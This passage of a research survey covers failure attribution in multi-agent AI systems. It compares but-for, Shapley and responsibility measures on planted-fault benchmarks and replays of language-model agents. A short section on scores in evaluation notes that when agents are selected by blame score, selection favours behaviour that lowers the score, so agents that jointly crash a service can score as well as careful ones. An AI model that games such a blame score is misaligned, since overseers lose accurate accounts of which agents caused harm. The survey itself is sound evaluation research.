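Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to matter. The details here come from an earlier working paper with the same title, by Falk and Szech (2017). In the main experiment, 124 participants each chose between saving a mouse and receiving €10 to have it killed. Another 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, simultaneously and without knowing what the others chose. If even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

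Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all of the groups' mice died. The laboratory mice were healthy but unsuitable for research and would all have been killed without the experiment, so it saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards. When they chose, they believed they were deciding whether a mouse that might otherwise live should die.

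Participants' beliefs fit the explanation that they felt less pivotal. A group member who put the chance that all the others would save the mice 10 percentage points higher was 8.4 points less likely to kill. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else had chosen to kill, only one chose to kill. People might have adjusted their stated beliefs to excuse their choices, so Falk and Szech also asked 87 outsiders to predict behaviour in a follow-up experiment. The outsiders' beliefs were similar to the participants'.

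The follow-up replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated, and in groups a single selfish choice destroyed the whole donation of €120. The selfish share was 39.7% among people deciding alone, 58.3% in groups that chose simultaneously and 72.1% in groups that chose sequentially. Only two of the 30 sequential groups saved the donation, and none of the simultaneous groups did. In an unexpected second round, after people had learned how their group did, the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the sequential ones, but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

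Many participants thus seem to apply something like a but-for penalty to themselves, with guilt in place of money. In the groups, each could be fairly sure that someone else would kill the mice anyway, so the expected guilt was smaller than the €10. But about 18% of the group members who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still chose to save the mice. We can't infer from these results how an AI agent would choose, but they show that the bad equilibrium in the care game can occur in practice among people.

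### Penalties in training and scores in evaluation

A harm penalty in training has to make care worthwhile even when the other agents are still careless. If we count both care and harm, the team in the care game scores −100 when both agents are careless, −130 when only one is careful and −60 when both are. Agents that start out careless and change one at a time must pass through a worse outcome to reach the best one. A difference reward that counts both care and harm discourages the first step, because the team's score falls by 30. The split penalty makes the same step worth 20 to the agent that takes it. Once one agent is careful, both kinds of penalty encourage the other to follow.

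A developer who knows the cost of care can use a simpler penalty. Here, a penalty of more than 30 for every agent that helped cause the failure would be enough. The developer could also start training with careful agents, because it is stable for both agents to be careful even under the but-for penalty. But large penalties can make agents too cautious when some of the risky activity is worth having, as with the two bursts that SERVER can handle. If agents learn gradually, the developer should check whether a small improvement ever increases the penalty, as it can with the Shapley value.

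Blame scores don't need to encourage care if nobody uses them to reward or select agents. An evaluator can choose a measure for the information it gives, and report a Shapley share even if it would sometimes penalize an improvement. The evaluator can also use the lowest plausible figure for each agent without weakening any deterrent. But once a developer starts keeping the agents with the lowest blame and replacing the rest, selection favours whatever behaviour lowers the score. If the score is a but-for measure, five agents that bring down a service together will score as well as five that kept it running.

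## Tests on failures whose causes are known

Evaluators who report blame scores need to know whether their method finds the right contributors. They can't check this on ordinary failures, because usually nobody knows for certain what caused them. Some researchers therefore take a successful run, add one or more faults, confirm that the run now fails, and test whether a method finds those faults.

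### Lost messages in a payment system

Sharma built 545 test episodes in which simulated agents handle payment problems. The planted faults are messages between financial systems that are missing, late, duplicated or out of order. Although the contributors are messages instead of agents, 126 episodes have the structure of TWO KEYS, where the loss needs two faults, and 70 have the structure of TWO FIRES, where either of two faults is enough. Another 169 episodes have one harmful fault. In the remaining 180, no fault does any harm and the agent loses money through its own decisions.

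Every episode also contains extra faults that do no harm even alongside the planted ones. An earlier version without them was too easy, since always naming the earliest message scored 100%. The table shows how often each method's first-named cause was real.

| Method | One fault | Both faults needed | Either fault enough | Agent's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% |
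| Change only the agent's steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest joint repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repairing one message at a time scores 0% when either fault is enough to cause the failure, because the other fault still causes it after the repair. Both campers in TWO FIRES have a difference reward of zero for the same reason.

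Sharma calls the smallest joint repair a "minimal sufficient set" because repairing those messages is sufficient to remove the loss. We called it a minimal repair set in the five cases.

Both methods score perfectly, but they report different things. When the loss requires both faults, repairing either one removes it, so the search stops after finding one and doesn't report the other. The test counts this as correct because the message the search found is a real cause. The Shapley value identifies both faults, but it splits the loss equally between them whether the operator has to repair one message or two. In one episode, an agent handling a $24.99 order never received confirmation of the payment, and the merchant ended up $28 worse off than with a fully informed decision. The Shapley calculation assigned $14 to the lost confirmation and $14 to a reordering at the bank. Repairing either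 fault would have saved the whole $28, but the two amounts don't show this. An operator who wants to know both what contributed and what to fix would need both methods.

The search took an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley value, and repairing the messages it found recovered all of the $82,488.60 that the faults had cost. Repairing one message at a time recovered 82.4%. But the search never had to find more than two messages in the 320 episodes where Sharma checked the size of the repair. In SERVER, where any successful repair must restrain three agents, finding all the minimal repair sets took 25 tests.

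Overdetermined losses were fairly rare when Sharma did not plant them. In 5.6% of the episodes where faults caused a loss, no single repair made any difference, but repairing everything did. In 27.8%, the effects of the single repairs did not add up to the total effect. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so we can't infer from them how common such losses are in real payment systems.

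The second row of the table shows why the choice of players matters. A method that can change only the agent's steps assigns all the blame to the agent, and here it attributed to agents $114,383.40 of losses that came from faulty messages. Sharma points out that this follows from the method's design and needed no experiment. A more serious limitation is that all the agents were fixed programs, which do the same thing every time in the same situation. One replay is therefore enough to find out what would have happened, but it may not be enough for a language model, which may act differently on each run.

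### A failure that needs two wrong steps

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this randomness by running the agent many times from the same point. To test a step, the method has the same model choose that step again, lets the run continue, and measures how often the run still ends badly. The result is a probability instead of a yes or no.

One of Shah's tests uses a small artificial model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a step goes wrong when the model chooses it again. If the model chooses both steps of a failed run again, the run fails with probability *q*², so the two errors together account for 1 − *q*² of the failure. Shah reports a total of 0.91, so *q* is 0.3.

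Measuring one step at a time gives the wrong total, and the direction of the error depends on how we treat the other step:

- If the other step stays wrong, choosing this one again reduces the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3. Each step has an effect of 0.7, and the two add up to 1.4.
- If the model also chooses the other step again, keeping this one wrong raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. Each step has an effect of 0.21, and the two add up to 0.42.

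As *q* gets smaller, these totals approach 2 and 0, so we count the failure twice or not at all. The Shapley value averages the two effects: ½(0.7) + ½(0.21) = 0.455 for each step. Shah's program used sampling to estimate values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter.

The program can also pick out a single step using less computation. To find the last point at which the agent could have saved the run, it redoes a step and everything after it, and picks the latest step where this still clearly reduces the chance of failure. In this failure, starting again from the first step has an effect of 0.91 and starting from the second has an effect of 0.7, so the program picks only the second step.

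Shah did not test a failure where either error is enough, but we can work out what would happen with the same *q*. Restarting from the first step gives the model a new chance at both steps. The run succeeds only if both go right, so the effect is the probability of that, 0.7² = 0.49. Restarting from the second step has no effect, because the first error is still there. The rule would now identify only the first step. The Shapley value would give each step 0.245, for a total of 0.49, because the run would have failed 51% of the time anyway.

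*CausalFlow* (2026) also changes one step at a time and reruns the later steps. A step scores 1 if at least one proposed replacement turns the failure into a success. If two agents independently make errors that are each enough to cause the failure, neither agent's step can score 1 unless the rerun happens to remove the other error.

### Accidents among agents and robots

Du and Chen tested their auditing system on language models and simulated robots. The system discards commands whose effects never arrived, then gives each agent Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Before reporting a cause, it replays the incident without that cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. An agent is culpable only if it also breached a duty.

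In the language-model test, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. The aggregator had a duty to combine the solvers' answers in a specified way. Du and Chen injected faults and replayed the runs to check what caused the failures. They expected few failures to have joint causes, but in 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible. The answer would have been right if either had done its job, so these failures resemble TWO KEYS.

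The next table gives each method's error, measured as the distance between the responsibility it assigned and the planted responsibility. Lower is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the record | 0.589 |
| One step at a time | 0.408 |
| Du and Chen's system without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Du and Chen's system with duties, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
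| Du and Chen's system with duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The duties account for most of the improvement. Without them, the system had the same error as testing one step at a time. Chockler and Halpern's degree differs from the but-for test only when causes are redundant, so the equal errors suggest that these failures contained little or no overdetermination. The full system did worse than the Shapley value when a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, ran the agents. Its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

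CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents that Du and Chen based on 42 public accident records, includes cases with redundant causes. In one kind of case, two commands are each sufficient to cause the accident. Its "twin" has an identical record, but a lock stopped the second command from taking effect. Other cases involve preemption, a required halt that nobody ordered, and a chain of commands. The errors below are averages over 300 accidents of each kind.

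| Case | Du and Chen's system | One at a time | Shapley value | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient commands | 0 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Second command had no effect | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.017 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Missing halt | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Chain of commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The first two rows show why the system checks effects before it assigns blame. Their written records are identical, so a judge that sees only the record must give the same answer for both, but naming one culprit is right in the second row and wrong in the first.

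The Shapley value would divide the harm equally between two sufficient causes, but it does badly in the first row because, Du and Chen explain, it also assigns responsibility to agents that broke no duty. Without the duties, their own system's error in that row rises to 0.667, so the comparison is stronger evidence for including duties than against the Shapley formula.

They also created 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Their system blamed no one, while the language-model judge blamed someone every time, though the instructions allowed it to answer "NONE". The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, and a newer one might be more likely to find nobody at fault.

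### Why planting a cause doesn't settle its share

In Sharma's episodes, we know which messages caused the loss because removing them restores a run that went well. That procedure doesn't determine whether the right division is $14 each or $20 and $8. A rule that gave 90% to one real cause and 10% to the other would also have scored 100%, because the test checks only which cause ranks first.

Du and Chen's test does include amounts of responsibility, such as 1/2 for each of two sufficient commands. But these come from Chockler and Halpern's definition, combined with a list of duties, and the system uses the same definition. The system's zero error is therefore good evidence that it applies the definition correctly, even when a command never took effect, but not that the definition is right. If Zimmerman had written the answers, each of the two commands might have had a responsibility of 1,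 and the system would have been wrong in every such case.

The duties assigned to agents matter as much as the formula for dividing blame. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. Shah's test shows that sampling comes close to the exact Shapley value of 0.455, which is useful if we already want the Shapley value.

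### Benchmarks with one right answer

Most tests of failure attribution with language models avoid the question of shares by allowing only one culprit. The best known is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts read the records and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write its rule as a formula:

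i* = min { i : correcting step i alone turns the failure into a success }.

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the right answer. In TWO KEYS, both operators qualify, and the one who turned a key first takes all the blame. In TWO FIRES, correcting one camper's act doesn't save the house, so neither camper qualifies and the formula gives no answer. This problem may not arise when agents take turns, because correcting an early message can also change what later agents do. It still arises if the later agent would have made its mistake anyway.

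*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected a failure. This gives much firmer evidence about the cause than an expert's reading, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that each label comes from a single injected error. If a run would have succeeded without that error, its failure can't be overdetermined by two planted errors that were each enough to cause it.

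*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures. It also has one answer per failure, but that answer is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. Under Who&When's rule the agent is to blame, because correcting it would have saved the run, but under TraceElephant's rule the verifier is, because the run was still recoverable until the check. Under Du and Chen's system, both would be responsible if each had breached a duty. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of Who&When's failures, a verifier or orchestrator that was not the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive error.

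Even the highest scores in three recent comparisons of methods are far from perfect, especially for finding the exact step.

| Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs from automatically built teams | 68.8% | 54.0% |
| *Who&When Pro*, three subsets | 59.9–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% |
| TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |

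For the first row, Liao and colleagues trace how errors spread between steps, then ask a language model whether correcting a suspected step would have helped. The 68.8% is from an earlier method they used for comparison. The 54.0% and the step scores for *Who&When Pro* come from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), which checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. The TraceElephant scores are averages for a method that could rerun the system and was given the correct answer to the task. The methods used different underlying models, so small gaps between their scores may not mean much.

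A perfect score would show only that a method agrees with the rule for choosing one culprit. A method that correctly reported both keys, or both fires, would be marked wrong for not choosing one.

### Several opinions and several culprits

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is one right answer about what caused a failure. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 failed runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

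MP-Bench keeps these disagreements and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. A method scores higher, up to a maximum of 1, the closer its ranking is to the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on runs from automatically built teams. Random guesses scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

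This is a more realistic test of how people analyse failures, but disagreement among experts is different from overdetermination. If one expert in three marks a step, that doesn't make the step a third responsible. The experts may have different ideas of how the agents should have worked, such as whether to search the web before writing code. Experts might also agree about an overdetermined case, with all three marking both fires in TWO FIRES.

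In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) allow several agents to be at fault in the same run. For each type of error, their method first checks whether the whole record supports it, and only then looks for the agents responsible. They measure success with an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the right answers and few wrong ones. The best F1 for naming both the agent and its type of error was about 12% on Aegis-Bench, a benchmark with planted errors, and 7% on Who&When. The best F1 for naming only the agents was about 65% on Aegis-Bench.

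A list of culprits can name all five agents in SERVER, but it doesn't record how their acts combined. For example, the list is {A, B} in both TWO FIRES and TWO KEYS.

### Replaying language-model agents

Researchers can also judge a diagnosis by its results, without labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects 62 failures by language-model agents in a simulated back office for an online shop. A second model reads the failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The simulator returns to the point of that action, substitutes the replacement and lets the original agent continue, repeating this process for a total of five runs. The score is how much more often the agent succeeds with the replacement than when it repeats its original action.

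Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between the 13 current models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. Since a diagnosis is allowed to change only one action, a failure that needs two repairs counts as solved only if the agent makes the second repair itself. Some of the five might need two repairs, or they might just be hard to diagnose.

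Replays also cast doubt on labels that come from reading a record. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps that four language-model judges had marked as mistakes. The judges may have marked harmless steps. But if an earlier error had already made success impossible, a second error sufficient to cause failure would not reduce the chance either, just as the difference reward assigns nothing to an extra agent in SERVER.

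A more direct test would plant an overdetermined failure among language-model agents, but no one seems to have run one yet. Sharma tests redundant causes without language models, and Du and Chen's language-model failures are nearly all joint ones that either agent could have prevented. Agyemang and colleagues already had 11 coding agents overload a real account, but they were studying how to prevent failures, not how to assign blame. SERVER would make a good test. If researchers set the server's limit themselves, they would know which sets of agents could bring it down and could check whether a method finds all five.

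Such a test would also need reliable replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. A fixed program took the agent's place, so any difference had to come from the replay. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.
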